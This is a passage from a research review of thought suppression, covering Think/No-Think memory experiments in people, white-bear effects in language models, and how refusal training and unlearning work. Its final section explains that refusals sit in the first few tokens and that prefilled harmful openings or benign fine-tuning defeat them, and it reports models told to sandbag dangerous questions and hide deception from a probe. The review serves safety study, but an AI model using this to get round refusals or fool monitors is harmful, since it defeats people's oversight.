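Participants first learn pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach", until the first word reliably brings the second to mind. In the next phase, they see only the first words, usually for about three seconds at a time. For some pairs, they have to recall the second word. For others, they have to keep looking at the first word while preventing the second from coming to mind. Each of these first words typically appears 8 to 12 times. A third set, the baseline pairs, doesn't appear in this phase. Finally,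 in a test they weren't expecting, participants try to recall every second word.

The result of interest is called suppression-induced forgetting:

forgetting = share of baseline words recalled − share of No-Think words recalled

Researchers need to compare No-Think words with baseline words, for which participants see no reminders, because practice can strengthen the Think words. If they compared No-Think words only with Think words, people could seem to have forgotten words that they had merely not practised. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, 32 participants recalled 95% of baseline words, 94.5% of Think words and 89.7% of No-Think words, so the forgetting was 5.3 percentage points. They remembered the No-Think words less well than the baseline words even though they had seen a reminder of each No-Think word many times, which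 would normally help memory.

This could mean that suppression weakened the link between the two words or made the second word itself harder to recall. To tell these apart, some experimenters give a new clue in the final test, such as "insect – r". If people still have trouble recalling "roach", the problem isn't just the link with "ordeal". Researchers often find forgetting with new clues too, though less consistently.

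Participants might also hold back words they think the experimenter doesn't want to hear. The forgetting persisted when experimenters paid people for every word they recalled correctly, which makes this explanation less likely.

People can keep the second word out of mind in two main ways. In direct suppression, they stop themselves from remembering it without putting another thought in its place. In thought substitution, they use the reminder to bring up something else, much as Wegner's students used the Volkswagen. Both cause forgetting, but a substitute may do so just by competing with the original word. Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, found that substitution caused more forgetting than direct suppression when the final test used the original reminder, and less when it used a new one. This is to be expected if substitution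 works mainly by linking the original reminder to a competing thought.

In many studies, participants also report after each trial whether the unwanted word came to mind never, briefly or often. These intrusions become less frequent with repeated attempts to suppress the word, a decline that Nardo and Anderson describe as exceptionally robust. This is the clearest difference from the first white bear experiment, where the thought came more and more often after the ban ended.

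### How reliable the forgetting is

Clark and colleagues combined 500 effects from 120 studies and found an average d of about 0.20 to 0.40. People recalled around 6 percentage points fewer suppressed words with the original reminders and 5 to 6 points fewer with new ones. In recognition tests, the difference was 2 to 4 points. More repetitions increased forgetting in tests with the original reminders. Results varied a good deal between studies. Anderson co-authored the paper and much of the other research in this area.

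On this evidence, suppression causes real but modest forgetting. If a participant suppresses 50 words, they might fail to recall three that they would otherwise have remembered. *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026) found that suppression didn't make people slower to recall words later, so the words they still remember seem to come back at the normal speed.

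Nardo and Anderson count more than a hundred published studies, about a dozen of them failed replications. *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, by Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, reported three experiments in which people responded to reminders 1, 8 or 16 times. None reproduced the original result. Ineke Wessel and colleagues (2020) published a set of early attempts that had previously gone unpublished. These gave mixed results with the original reminders and mostly showed no forgetting with new ones. The results with new reminders matter more than the number of failures, because such tests provide the main behavioural evidence that suppression acts on the memory itself.

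*Suppression-induced forgetting*, a preregistered replication that ran the task online with 150 people, found almost no effect (d = 0.03 for the original reminders and 0.06 for new ones). Nardo and Anderson report that the same team later found a clear effect using the same procedure in a laboratory. They suspect that online sessions produce poorer data, but acknowledge that other online studies have succeeded. The effect can easily disappear if tired or uncooperative participants stop following the instructions, though researchers could use that explanation to excuse any failure to find the effect.

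A replication with about 4,000 participants in 21 countries should provide a better answer, especially because its organisers include sceptics. Van Schie (2026) presented the project in a conference talk in May, *Controlling Unwanted Memories*.

### What happens in the brain

Anderson, Crespo-Garcia and Subbulakshmi (2024), in *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Inhibitory Control of Thought*, argue that people stop memories partly with the same brain areas that they use to stop movements. When someone sees a reminder and suppresses the memory, activity rises in two areas of the right prefrontal cortex and drops in the hippocampus, which is essential for recalling events. Hippocampal activity can fall below the level seen when people look at a cross on the screen, which suggests that suppressing a memory involves more than failing to recall it.

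In one study that the review describes, 24 people alternated between the Think/No-Think task and the stop-signal task. A computer classifier trained to recognise patterns of prefrontal activity while they stopped key presses could also detect when they were suppressing memories. The prefrontal areas appeared to reduce activity in the motor cortex when people stopped a movement and in the hippocampus when they suppressed a memory.

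Brain scans can't easily show whether the prefrontal cortex influences the hippocampus or the reverse, so Anderson and colleagues also cite recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 25 patients. When these patients tried to forget something they had just seen, prefrontal activity came 100 to 130 milliseconds before the related change in the hippocampus. However, only six patients had electrodes in both places, and the task involved blocking a new memory rather than stopping the recall of an old one. People who are quick to stop a movement also don't always forget more when they try to suppress a memory, so whatever the two abilities share isn't enough to predict one from the other.

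Thought substitution instead mainly involves the left prefrontal cortex, and hippocampal activity doesn't drop, because the person is still recalling something. This supports treating the two strategies as different processes, even though both keep the unwanted word out of mind.

### Training people to suppress their fears

Learning to forget a word such as "roach" in an experiment may have little to do with controlling a real worry. In 2023 Zulkayda Mamat and Anderson published *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, a study of 120 adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over three days, participants saw reminders of possible future events and practised stopping themselves from imagining them. One group practised on events they feared, and a comparison group practised on neutral events.

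Mamat and Anderson found no sign of a rebound in the first group, whose members did not become more preoccupied with their fears. They remembered the suppressed fears less well, and found them less vivid and less frightening. Mamat, Levy and Bayley add that participants who probably had post-traumatic stress disorder still reported better mental health three months later if they had practised suppressing their fears, but not if they had practised suppressing neutral events. More than 80% of those trained said they had kept using the technique.

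The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, since both groups spent time with the researchers and learned the same skill. But the evidence of benefit comes largely from people's reports of their own feelings, and people who have spent three days working on their fears may expect to feel better. Laboratory forgetting can also fade, and in studies of personal memories that Nardo and Anderson review, it had disappeared when researchers retested people a few months later. Any lasting benefit may therefore come from continued use of the technique or from greater confidence, rather than from permanent loss of the memory.

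### How both sets of results could be right

In the Think/No-Think task, a reminder shows people when to suppress a thought, and they can stop a few seconds later. In the white bear task, they have to keep the thought away for five minutes without knowing when it will come. If ironic process theory is right about the monitor, it should interfere with suppression most during a long period like this.

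The white bear instructions also name the forbidden thought, so people have to remember the instruction without thinking of a white bear. In the Think/No-Think task, they can follow the instruction while reading only "ordeal", so the word "roach" never has to appear. Anderson regards naming the thought as the most serious flaw in the white bear method. Niczyporuk disagrees, partly because people with an unwanted thought in daily life usually know what it is. She also points out that unwanted words do sometimes come to mind in the Think/No-Think task, and that people can then push them out and still forget them later.

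Research on these moments suggests a distinction between two stages of control. An experiment in a 2026 Cognitive Neuroscience Society (CNS) conference abstract compared pushing out a thought already in mind with stopping a memory from coming to mind. Brain activity differed between the two, but when a memory broke through during an attempt to stop it, the activity began to resemble the pattern for pushing a thought out. The white bear task probably relies much more on pushing thoughts out, because the instruction itself puts the bear in mind.

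The tasks also measure different things, since white bear studies mostly count how often a thought occurs, while Think/No-Think studies test whether someone can recall a particular item. Frequency and recall can change in different directions. People who try not to think of a white bear don't forget what one is, and someone who can't recall that "ordeal" was paired with "roach" might still think about cockroaches often. A rebound in one task would therefore not strictly contradict forgetting in the other, even if the rebound were well established.

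The two tasks partly overlap. Niczyporuk cites brain scans that show some of the same areas active in both, and a study in which people who had more intrusions in one task also tended to have more in the other. A more decisive experiment would use the same thoughts in both tasks, vary whether the instruction names them, and measure how often the thoughts return and how well people remember them.

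### What "suppression backfires" can fairly mean

The phrase covers several claims, some better supported than others. People certainly still have thoughts they are trying to suppress, and those thoughts probably come to mind more easily when something else takes up their attention. There is much weaker evidence that people think about something more after they stop suppressing it, and the Think/No-Think results count against any general rule that trying to avoid a memory strengthens it.

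Most laboratory studies of rebound last only a few minutes. Wang and colleagues include one in which 32 people dealt with their own intrusive thoughts over four days of everyday life. Those who tried to suppress the thoughts had far more of them than the comparison group (d = +1.67). The study is small, but it may be a better guide to persistent worries than a short laboratory session, because everyday life includes many distractions.

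High scores on a questionnaire called the White Bear Suppression Inventory correlate with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and many people have concluded from this that suppression harms mental health. Niczyporuk points out that some of the items measure whether people try to avoid thoughts, while others measure how often unwanted thoughts trouble them. When researchers separate the two, the second kind accounts for most of the link with mental illness. People who have more unwanted thoughts also have more reason to suppress them, so even a link with suppression wouldn't show that suppression caused the illness.

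Suppression can do harm without any rebound. The treatments that clinical guidelines recommend first for post-traumatic stress disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder include exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face the thoughts that distress them. This is meant to teach them that the thoughts are not dangerous, so that the fear gradually weakens. Someone who successfully suppressed every thought of a car crash for a year might be just as frightened the next time they got into a car.

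## Telling a language model not to mention something

Companies often control their chatbots with plain instructions such as "do not mention violence". Such an instruction names the thing to avoid, which Anderson considers the worst flaw of the white bear experiment. The forbidden word also stays in the model's input throughout the reply.

Several researchers have looked for a white bear effect in language models, and some report finding one. Their results depend heavily on what they compare the ban with, because naming a word can make a model more likely to use it even when the prompt doesn't ban it.

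### A reported rebound in nine models

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine openly available models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They built 5,000 prompts, each with a topic, a ban and some distracting text. In one prompt, the topic is farm animals, the ban is on mentioning sheep, and the distracting text is about cows and pigs. The distracting text was up to 1,024 tokens long and was of three kinds: semantic (text on the same topic that avoids the banned word), syntactic (grammatical filler with little content) and repetition (a restatement of the surrounding text).

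After the distractor, the researchers recorded the probability that the next token would be the forbidden word. They expressed it as surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Their measure of rebound is the drop in surprisal compared with the longest distractors:

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(word after a distractor of length ℓ) − average log₂ p(word after the longest 5% of distractors)

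Each extra bit means the word is twice as likely. With semantic distractors, Δ peaked above 10 bits in every model except GPT-OSS-20B, so at its peak the forbidden word was more than a thousand times as likely as after the longest distractors.

Mann and colleagues chose this baseline because they expected the instruction's effect to have faded by then, leaving the word's natural probability. But a thousand tokens about cows would make "sheep" less likely even without the instruction. Suppose a model gives "sheep" a 3% chance when nobody has mentioned sheep, 1% straight after a ban, and 0.01% after a long passage about cows. The ban cut the probability by two thirds, yet Δ is log₂(1%/0.01%), or about 6.6 bits, which counts as strong rebound. An instruction to write about sheep could give an even larger Δ, because its effect would fade too.

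They also define a second measure, which compares each prompt with one that leaves out the ban. This comparison is closer to what a user wants to know, but the prompt without the ban also lacks the banned word, so any priming by that word still counts as rebound. Neither measure covers the period after suppression ends, because the ban stays in place throughout.

The results don't look much like the human ones either. In people, a second task seems to make suppression harder. In the models, Δ was largest after short distractors, and in every model except GPT-OSS-20B it had halved before distractors reached the 25th percentile of length. This would be expected if the influence of a recently named word fades with distance. Mann and colleagues report that semantic distractors caused the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest, but by their measure of total rebound, semantic distractors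 ranked first in only five of the nine models, and repetition ranked first in one, Bloom.

At least five of the models, including GPT-2 Small and Bloom, are base models that were not trained to follow instructions. A base model processes "do not mention sheep" mostly as text that contains the word "sheep".

GPT-OSS-20B, which has had such training, showed almost no rebound with any distractor. Mann and colleagues suspect that its training relied more on synthetic data. The model was also one of the two that distinguished least between neutral and negative continuations about the same concept, so its probabilities on these bare templates may be unusual for reasons unrelated to suppression.

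A later version of the paper for the Cognitive Science Society, also titled *Don't Think of the White Bear*, has the same number of models and prompts and the same main conclusions. Its abstract omits the earlier claim that rebound intensifies with longer distractors. The measure could hardly have supported that claim, because Δ averages zero at the longest lengths by definition.

### What a ban does to the forbidden word

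Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complete 2,500 prompts with a single word, with and without a ban on a particular answer. Most of these prompts, such as "Spill the ___", strongly suggested one answer, and the ban named that answer. This experiment is closer to a Hayling test for language models than the sentence-completion study in the section on self-critique, although the Hayling test never names the word to avoid.

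Rana calls the word's probability without the ban P₀, and fitted this curve to 40,000 answers given under the ban:

P(using the forbidden word) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

Here σ is the same squeezing function that linear probes use. Under the ban, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The ban often failed, but it usually didn't make the word more likely. It raised the word's probability in about 16% of all prompts (27% of those where the model's most likely answer still broke the ban, and 13% of the others).

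Splitting the prompts by outcome exaggerates the contrast, because a prompt can only count as a failure if the word is still likely after the ban. Averaging over failures and successes avoids this. For the 903 prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures, so the average reduction was

(465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) / 903 ≈ 0.56

For the 1,004 prompts with P₀ below 0.2, where the model probably wouldn't have said the word anyway, the same calculation gives almost exactly zero, so the ban did no good on average. In 62 of these, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average and made it the model's most likely answer, which is the clearest evidence of priming in any of these studies. Banning a word did help a good deal when this model was about to say it.

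These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Rana found errors in the first version and reran every experiment. The figures cover one model and a task in which the forbidden word is usually the only good answer.

The party game Taboo allows more freedom in word choice. A player describes a word without using five related words so that someone else can guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two models 194 cards from the Italian version. Without the list of forbidden words, Google's Gemma 3 4B happened to avoid all of them in 34.0% of its descriptions. With the list and an instruction not to use the words, it followed the rules 91.2% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B followed the rules 72.2% of the time when it had to answer straight away and 97.4% when it could reason first.

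These rates would have fallen if naming the words had primed them strongly enough to outweigh the ban. People playing the same game followed the rules in 82.1% of their spontaneous descriptions and 97.5% of those they wrote with time to think, though each figure comes from only about 40 descriptions. Thinking first seems to have helped both people and the model.

However, human guessers found the right word for only 23% of the descriptions that models wrote under the instruction, compared with 38% when a program blocked the forbidden tokens during generation. Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructed models become overcautious and say too little. When they instead weakened the forbidden concepts in Gemma's activations, without naming them in the prompt, Gemma followed the rules only 55.7% of the time.

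### What stays readable inside the model

A model that follows an instruction not to mention a concept may still represent that concept in its activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They combined 17 concepts with 136 ordinary requests and added one of the five instructions in the table. They measured how similar the reply was to the concept by comparing numerical representations of the two.

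| Added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Replies analysed | Replies that name the concept | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 408 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| A request to include a white bear | 408 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| A ban on mentioning a white bear | 375 | 0% | 0.284 |
| A ban on mentioning a large white Arctic mammal | 380 | 0% | 0.282 |
| A ban on mentioning flowers | 408 | 12.3% | 0.299 |

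Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded replies that named the forbidden concept from their analyses of the two relevant bans, so the zeros don't show that the model always obeyed. The rows for those bans have 33 and 28 fewer replies than the others. If every missing reply had broken the ban, the true rates would be 8.1% and 6.9%, not far below the 10.0% with no instruction. The model also included the concept less than half the time when asked to, so it may not have been very good at following either kind of instruction.

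The evidence of semantic leakage is weak too. In matched comparisons, replies under the direct ban were slightly more similar to the forbidden concept than replies with no instruction (d = 0.23), a difference about a tenth as large as the effect of asking for the concept. But they were less similar to the concept than replies under the ban on flowers (d = −0.26), which suggests that any ban might shift replies toward the concept. The exclusions removed the replies most similar to the concept only from the direct-ban group, so the first difference may be too small and the second too large.

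Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes on every layer to look for the concept inside the model. Scores were consistently highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it banned the concept, and lowest when the concept was absent. With the indirect ban, for example, the average scores in Llama were 0.77, 0.55 and 0.14. The order was the same in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. In a strict analogue of the white bear effect, scores would be higher for the ban than for the request, and they say they did not find this overall.

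The probes could pick up a lot from the prompt itself. When a probe read only the tokens that named the concept, the ban and the request both scored 0.802 at layer 0, before the model had done any processing that could distinguish them. The indirect ban leaves out the name, but its phrase about a large white mammal in the Arctic still describes white bears. In one early-layer result, the ban scored well above the request, but that probe read the last token of the prompt. In the sample prompts, the ban ends with "white bear" and the request ends with "in the description".

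Testing whether the concept persists while the model writes requires measuring the reply, at points where the word doesn't appear. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic. He asked Claude models to copy out a sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote. He had already recorded the model's activations when someone asked about aquariums and subtracted its average activations for other words, which gave a direction, v, for the concept. He then compared v with the activations, a, at each token of the copied sentence:

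similarity = (a · v) / (|a| × |v|)

A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most models, the "don't think" condition was still above the baseline. However, the baseline came from words that weren't in the prompt, so a word might have exceeded it just by being named there.

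The LessWrong post *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b* repeats the experiment on a Google model and adds a condition in which nobody mentions the word. It also uses a more sensitive measure, in which a program translates activations into English descriptions and another model scores, from 0 to 100, how clearly each description refers to the concept. The average score was 54.4 when the model was told to think about the word, 1.2 when it was told not to, and 0.04 when nobody mentioned it. The forbidden concept was slightly more detectable than an unmentioned one, but very little of it appeared in the activations.

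In four cases, the model had to copy a sentence that contained the forbidden word, and it rewrote the sentence to avoid the word. For example, when told not to think about bread, it described fresh bread baking in an oven as "Warm material" that "was progressing within the heated compartment".

A second replication, *internal state control is a general property of llms*, covers 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the word more strongly than the baseline when told to think about it, and near or slightly above the baseline when told not to. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar difference in a model that also processes images. At a range of later layers, 95 to 99% of concepts were represented more strongly under "imagine" than under "do not think".

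Leaving out an irrelevant word is easier for a model than hiding information it needs. *internal state control is a general property of llms* also describes a test in which two Qwen models were told to answer dangerous science questions wrongly on purpose. Telling them to suppress any sign of deception in their activations didn't lower the score of a probe trained to detect it, and they kept giving wrong answers. A model has to use information about a deception to carry it out, but it doesn't need the idea of an aquarium to copy out a sentence.

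### Heads that hold a word back

Some parts of a language model lower the probability of a word that other parts have made likely. The best-studied examples are attention heads, components that let the model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one.

Mann and colleagues switched off each of the more than one thousand attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one at a time, and measured the effect on the forbidden word. About 27% of the heads made the word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound effect. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were around layers 12 to 17. The largest effects changed the word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, by about 4. If nothing else changes, adding 4 to a word's logit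 multiplies its odds by about 55.

The amplifying heads may simply make any recently named word more likely, in which case their effect would not be evidence of a struggle between obedience and temptation. Testing this would require switching off the same heads after a sentence that mentions sheep without telling the model to avoid the word.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the probability of a word if earlier layers already predict it and it has appeared earlier in the text. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", some heads raise the probability of "Mary", and then the two suppressing heads attend to the earlier "Mary" and lower that probability. "Mary" is usually still the most likely next word, but by a smaller margin.

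The researchers tested what triggers the suppression by replacing the signal from the heads that make "Mary" more likely with one from unrelated text. Before the change, the suppressing heads paid more attention to "Mary" than to "John". Afterwards, the difference fell nearly to zero, to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. The suppression therefore depends on the word having already become likely. This meets Wessel and Anderson's condition for inhibition in people, that the thing inhibited must already be active.

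Copy suppression mainly curbs needless repetition, though, rather than enforcing bans. Mann and colleagues describe it as lowering the probability of forbidden words, but GPT-2 Small wasn't trained to obey bans, and the heads lower the probability of "Mary" although nobody has forbidden the name. Copy suppression might still help a ban work, because the ban puts the forbidden word into the text, where such heads can detect it.

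Copy suppression also makes experiments on single heads harder to interpret. If a researcher switches off a head that makes a word more likely, the suppressing heads suppress that word less, so the output changes less than expected. This self-repair could have hidden the importance of some of the heads that Mann and colleagues tested.

Rana found opposing effects in the Qwen model too. When the forbidden word was the obvious answer, attention in the last layer lowered the word's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Most of the gap between success and failure thus came from the feed-forward networks raising the logit more in failures, and only a little from attention lowering it less.

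### Giving the model something else to do

Wegner's students thought about a white bear less often afterwards if they had a red Volkswagen to think about instead. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something comparable with language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*.

Some researchers wanted examples of step-by-step reasoning to train other models on. They had questions and good answers but no reasoning, so they showed a model both and asked it to fill in the steps. The model may then justify the answer instead of working it out. An obvious remedy is to tell it not to reveal the answer until the end.

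Peng and colleagues measured dependence on the answer in three ways. The first counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. The second measures how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token:

dependence = average over tokens of [H(next token without the answer) − H(next token with the answer)]

Here H is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one is nearly certain. The third measures how much easier the answer is to predict from the reasoning. The table gives rescaled scores, and lower is better.

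| Instruction | Shared words | Influence on each token | Answer predictable from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| A stronger version with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model not to mention the answer removed a few of the answer's words but made the writing depend more on the answer. Having the model write its full reasoning from an outline reduced all three scores. The outline lists the kinds of step to take, such as planning or evaluating, with short summaries like "calculate the ratio" that leave out the values.

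The outline also produced better training material. Peng and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B on each kind of reasoning and tested it on multi-turn conversations. It scored 39.4 after training on reasoning written with the outline, 38.2 with no special instruction and 33.0 with the stronger ban.

They explain the ban's failure with ironic process theory, suggesting that the model has to keep checking for the answer to avoid it. Their measure shows greater dependence on the answer but can't establish that any checking took place. A writer who talks around an answer has to choose words with it in mind. Those words are easier to predict for someone who knows the answer, which would raise the score even without a separate checking process.

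The comparison with the Volkswagen is imperfect in other ways. The car had nothing to do with white bears and helped mainly after suppression ended, whereas the outline is part of the task and helped while the model was still writing. The outline also added a planning step, which might improve the reasoning even with no answer to conceal, and the rule against giving values in it is itself a small ban. Still, both results support giving a person or model something specific to do rather than telling them only what to avoid. Rana also recommends positive wording, as do Mann and colleagues, but neither tested it.

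### A stricter test for rebound

A fair test would ban a topic, lift the ban, and then let the model write freely. None of the experiments above does this. The lighthouse example at the start of this reference has this basic structure, but a real experiment would also have to rule out other explanations. The table shows one design, in which every model writes a story, is told that any earlier instruction no longer applies, and then writes a second story about the coast.

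| Group | What the user says before the first story | What the group controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Do not mention lighthouses | |
| Neutral mention | Last week someone wrote about lighthouses | Having read the word |
| Other ban | Do not mention bridges | Having had a ban lifted |
| No mention | Nothing about lighthouses | How often lighthouses appear by chance |

As before, the rebound would be the share of second stories with a lighthouse after the ban minus the share after the neutral mention. The word "lighthouse" should appear at the same distance from the second request in both groups, since its influence may fade. The first story should also be the same in every group, because a model that has just written about a lighthouse is likely to do so again. This is impossible with people, but a researcher can insert the same lighthouse-free story into every conversation as though the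 model had written it. The white bear experiment's control, an instruction to think about the target first, wouldn't work here because obeying it would put a lighthouse in the first story.

Lifting a ban might also act as a hint, because telling a model that it may now mention lighthouses could imply that the user wants one. The announcement should therefore be general and identical in every group. It should also be clear, because otherwise some models may keep following the old ban, which would hide a rebound. A second version of the experiment could put an unrelated task between the stories to test whether distraction affects the results.

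The researcher should count every reply, including those that break the rules, and let the model write whole stories, since a raised probability for one token may never affect the text. If the true rates were 16% after the ban and 10% after the neutral mention, about 490 stories per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The stories should test many different words, because a result found only with "lighthouse" might not apply to other words.

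Any rebound found this way would have to come from the text of the conversation, because the model's weights don't change as it writes. If the operator deletes the ban and starts a new conversation, nothing remains to cause a rebound. People can't clear their memories like this, and starting a new conversation doesn't remove avoidance that a model learned in training.

### How far small models are a guide

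Most of these results come from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Some findings probably carry over to larger models. The difference between "think" and "don't think" appeared in all 14 models in *internal state control is a general property of llms*, with no clear trend over a nearly thousandfold range of sizes. The post suggests that the instruction simply marks the sentence as more or less worth attention for certain attention heads, and a mechanism that basic is likely to exist in larger models too.

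In more capable models, a thought may fade before the final layer. Lindsey found that in older Claude models, the word they were thinking about remained detectable up to the last layer, where it could affect the next token. In newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.1, it faded to baseline before that layer. The replication found the same fading most clearly in the two largest Qwen models. Such fading would make a stray thought less likely to reach the reply, although even the smaller models nearly always copied the sentence correctly.

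Of these findings, the failure rates are the least likely to hold for current models. Rana's model had to give a one-word answer at once, whereas many current models can reason first. In the Taboo study, reasoning cut GPT-OSS-20B's failures from about 28% to under 3%. But a model may repeatedly write the forbidden word in its notes while working out how to avoid it, which could create a problem that these experiments barely examine. The strict test needs no access to a model's activations, so anyone who can pay to generate a few thousand short stories could run it on a current model.

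## Refusal training and unlearning: is the ability weakened or only blocked?

Refusal training affects every conversation a model has, unlike a ban in a prompt. The model might lose the ability to write harmful text, or it might keep the ability and almost never use it. Because the model refuses in either case, researchers have to try something that would bring the ability back into use if it were still there. They often fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples after its original training is finished.

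### How training makes a refusal likely

In the simplest form of refusal training, developers give the model a harmful request together with a sample refusal. For each token of the refusal, the training program calculates a loss:

loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave that token. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss. In the earlier poison recipe example, the model gave "Sorry" a probability of 2% before training, which is a loss of 3.9. Once "Sorry" is in place, the next word might already have a probability of 60%, which is a loss of only 0.5. The adjustments therefore mostly serve to make the opening of the reply more likely.

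In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) made it possible to adjust how often a model refuses without retraining it. They trained Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with one of two special markers, one for refusals and one for answers. The model refuses if the probability of the refusal marker is above a threshold that the developer sets. If that probability is 0.3, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.2 and answers at 0.5. With separate markers for five kinds of refusal, they could adjust most kinds with little effect on the others.

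### Safety a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training in models such as Llama 2 mostly affected the first few words of the reply. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training rarely started a refusal, but it could already continue one. It answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully on its own, 16.4% when the researchers started its reply with "I cannot", and 2.1% when they started it with "I apologize, but I cannot".

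To see where safety training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the two versions at each token of the answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D(t) = Σ p_trained(w) × log₂[p_trained(w) / p_base(w)], summed over every possible token w

In the poison example, training lowers the probability of "First" from 60% to 0.1% and raises that of "Sorry" from 2% to 98%. If all other tokens are grouped together, the divergence at that position is about 5.4 bits. If training only lowers the probability of a later word from 70% to 68%, the divergence is about 0.001 bits. Qi and colleagues found much larger divergence over the first few tokens than over later ones in both Llama and Gemma.

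This matters because of how the probabilities multiply:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose that once the model has written "First", it has a 90% chance of writing the rest of the recipe. Cutting the probability of "First" from 60% to 0.1% reduces the chance of the whole recipe from 54% to 0.09%. But if anything gets the model past this opening, it still has a 90% chance of writing the rest. When a reply already contained a few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models completed the answer more than half the time.

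Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. The sample refusals that people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. When developers instead reward a model for its own replies, nearly all of those replies soon start with a refusal, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that generating each token based on the text so far also favours this shallow solution.

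Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by supplying the missing examples. They wrote 256 in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In half of the training samples the harmful part was between 1 and 100 tokens long, and in the other half they left it out. They mixed these with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. After this training, Llama 2 completed a harmful answer 4.5% of the time when the reply already contained 40 tokens of it, down from 57%. Scores on general tests hardly changed. Other attacks also became less successful, though one still worked on 18% of requests, about half as often as before. This training brings a model closer to human stopping than ordinary refusal training does, because the model abandons a harmful response that is already under way.

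More recent methods also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages lowered the probability of harmful tokens about three times as much in total as the standard method did, and most of that advantage persisted 20 to 100 tokens into the answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment before it decides how to respond, and the effect of training is spread over the whole assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful answers become easier to detect from an ordinary model's activations as the answer gets longer. This information shows up mainly when researchers insert the marker that opens a new assistant turn, and much less in the text the model is writing. This fits the finding that models judge their own work better in a new conversation.

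Researchers have also traced refusal in some models to a small set of internal components. However, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

### How harmless training wears refusals away

Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own data, such as customer questions or computer code. This can weaken refusals even if the data contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by nearly 14 points, so the training evidently did wider damage as well, though the researchers describe the loss of general ability as much smaller than the loss of refusals. Qwen2.5 7B lost less than 5 points on the same test,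 but the share of harmful requests it answered still rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the method. LoRA takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. With LoRA, 100 examples did not weaken Llama's refusals, but after 5,000 examples the model answered 44.8% of harmful requests.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied what a model loses when fine-tuning on harmless data weakens its refusals. They fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions caused most of the damage, while training on mathematics and medical exam questions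 mostly left refusals intact.

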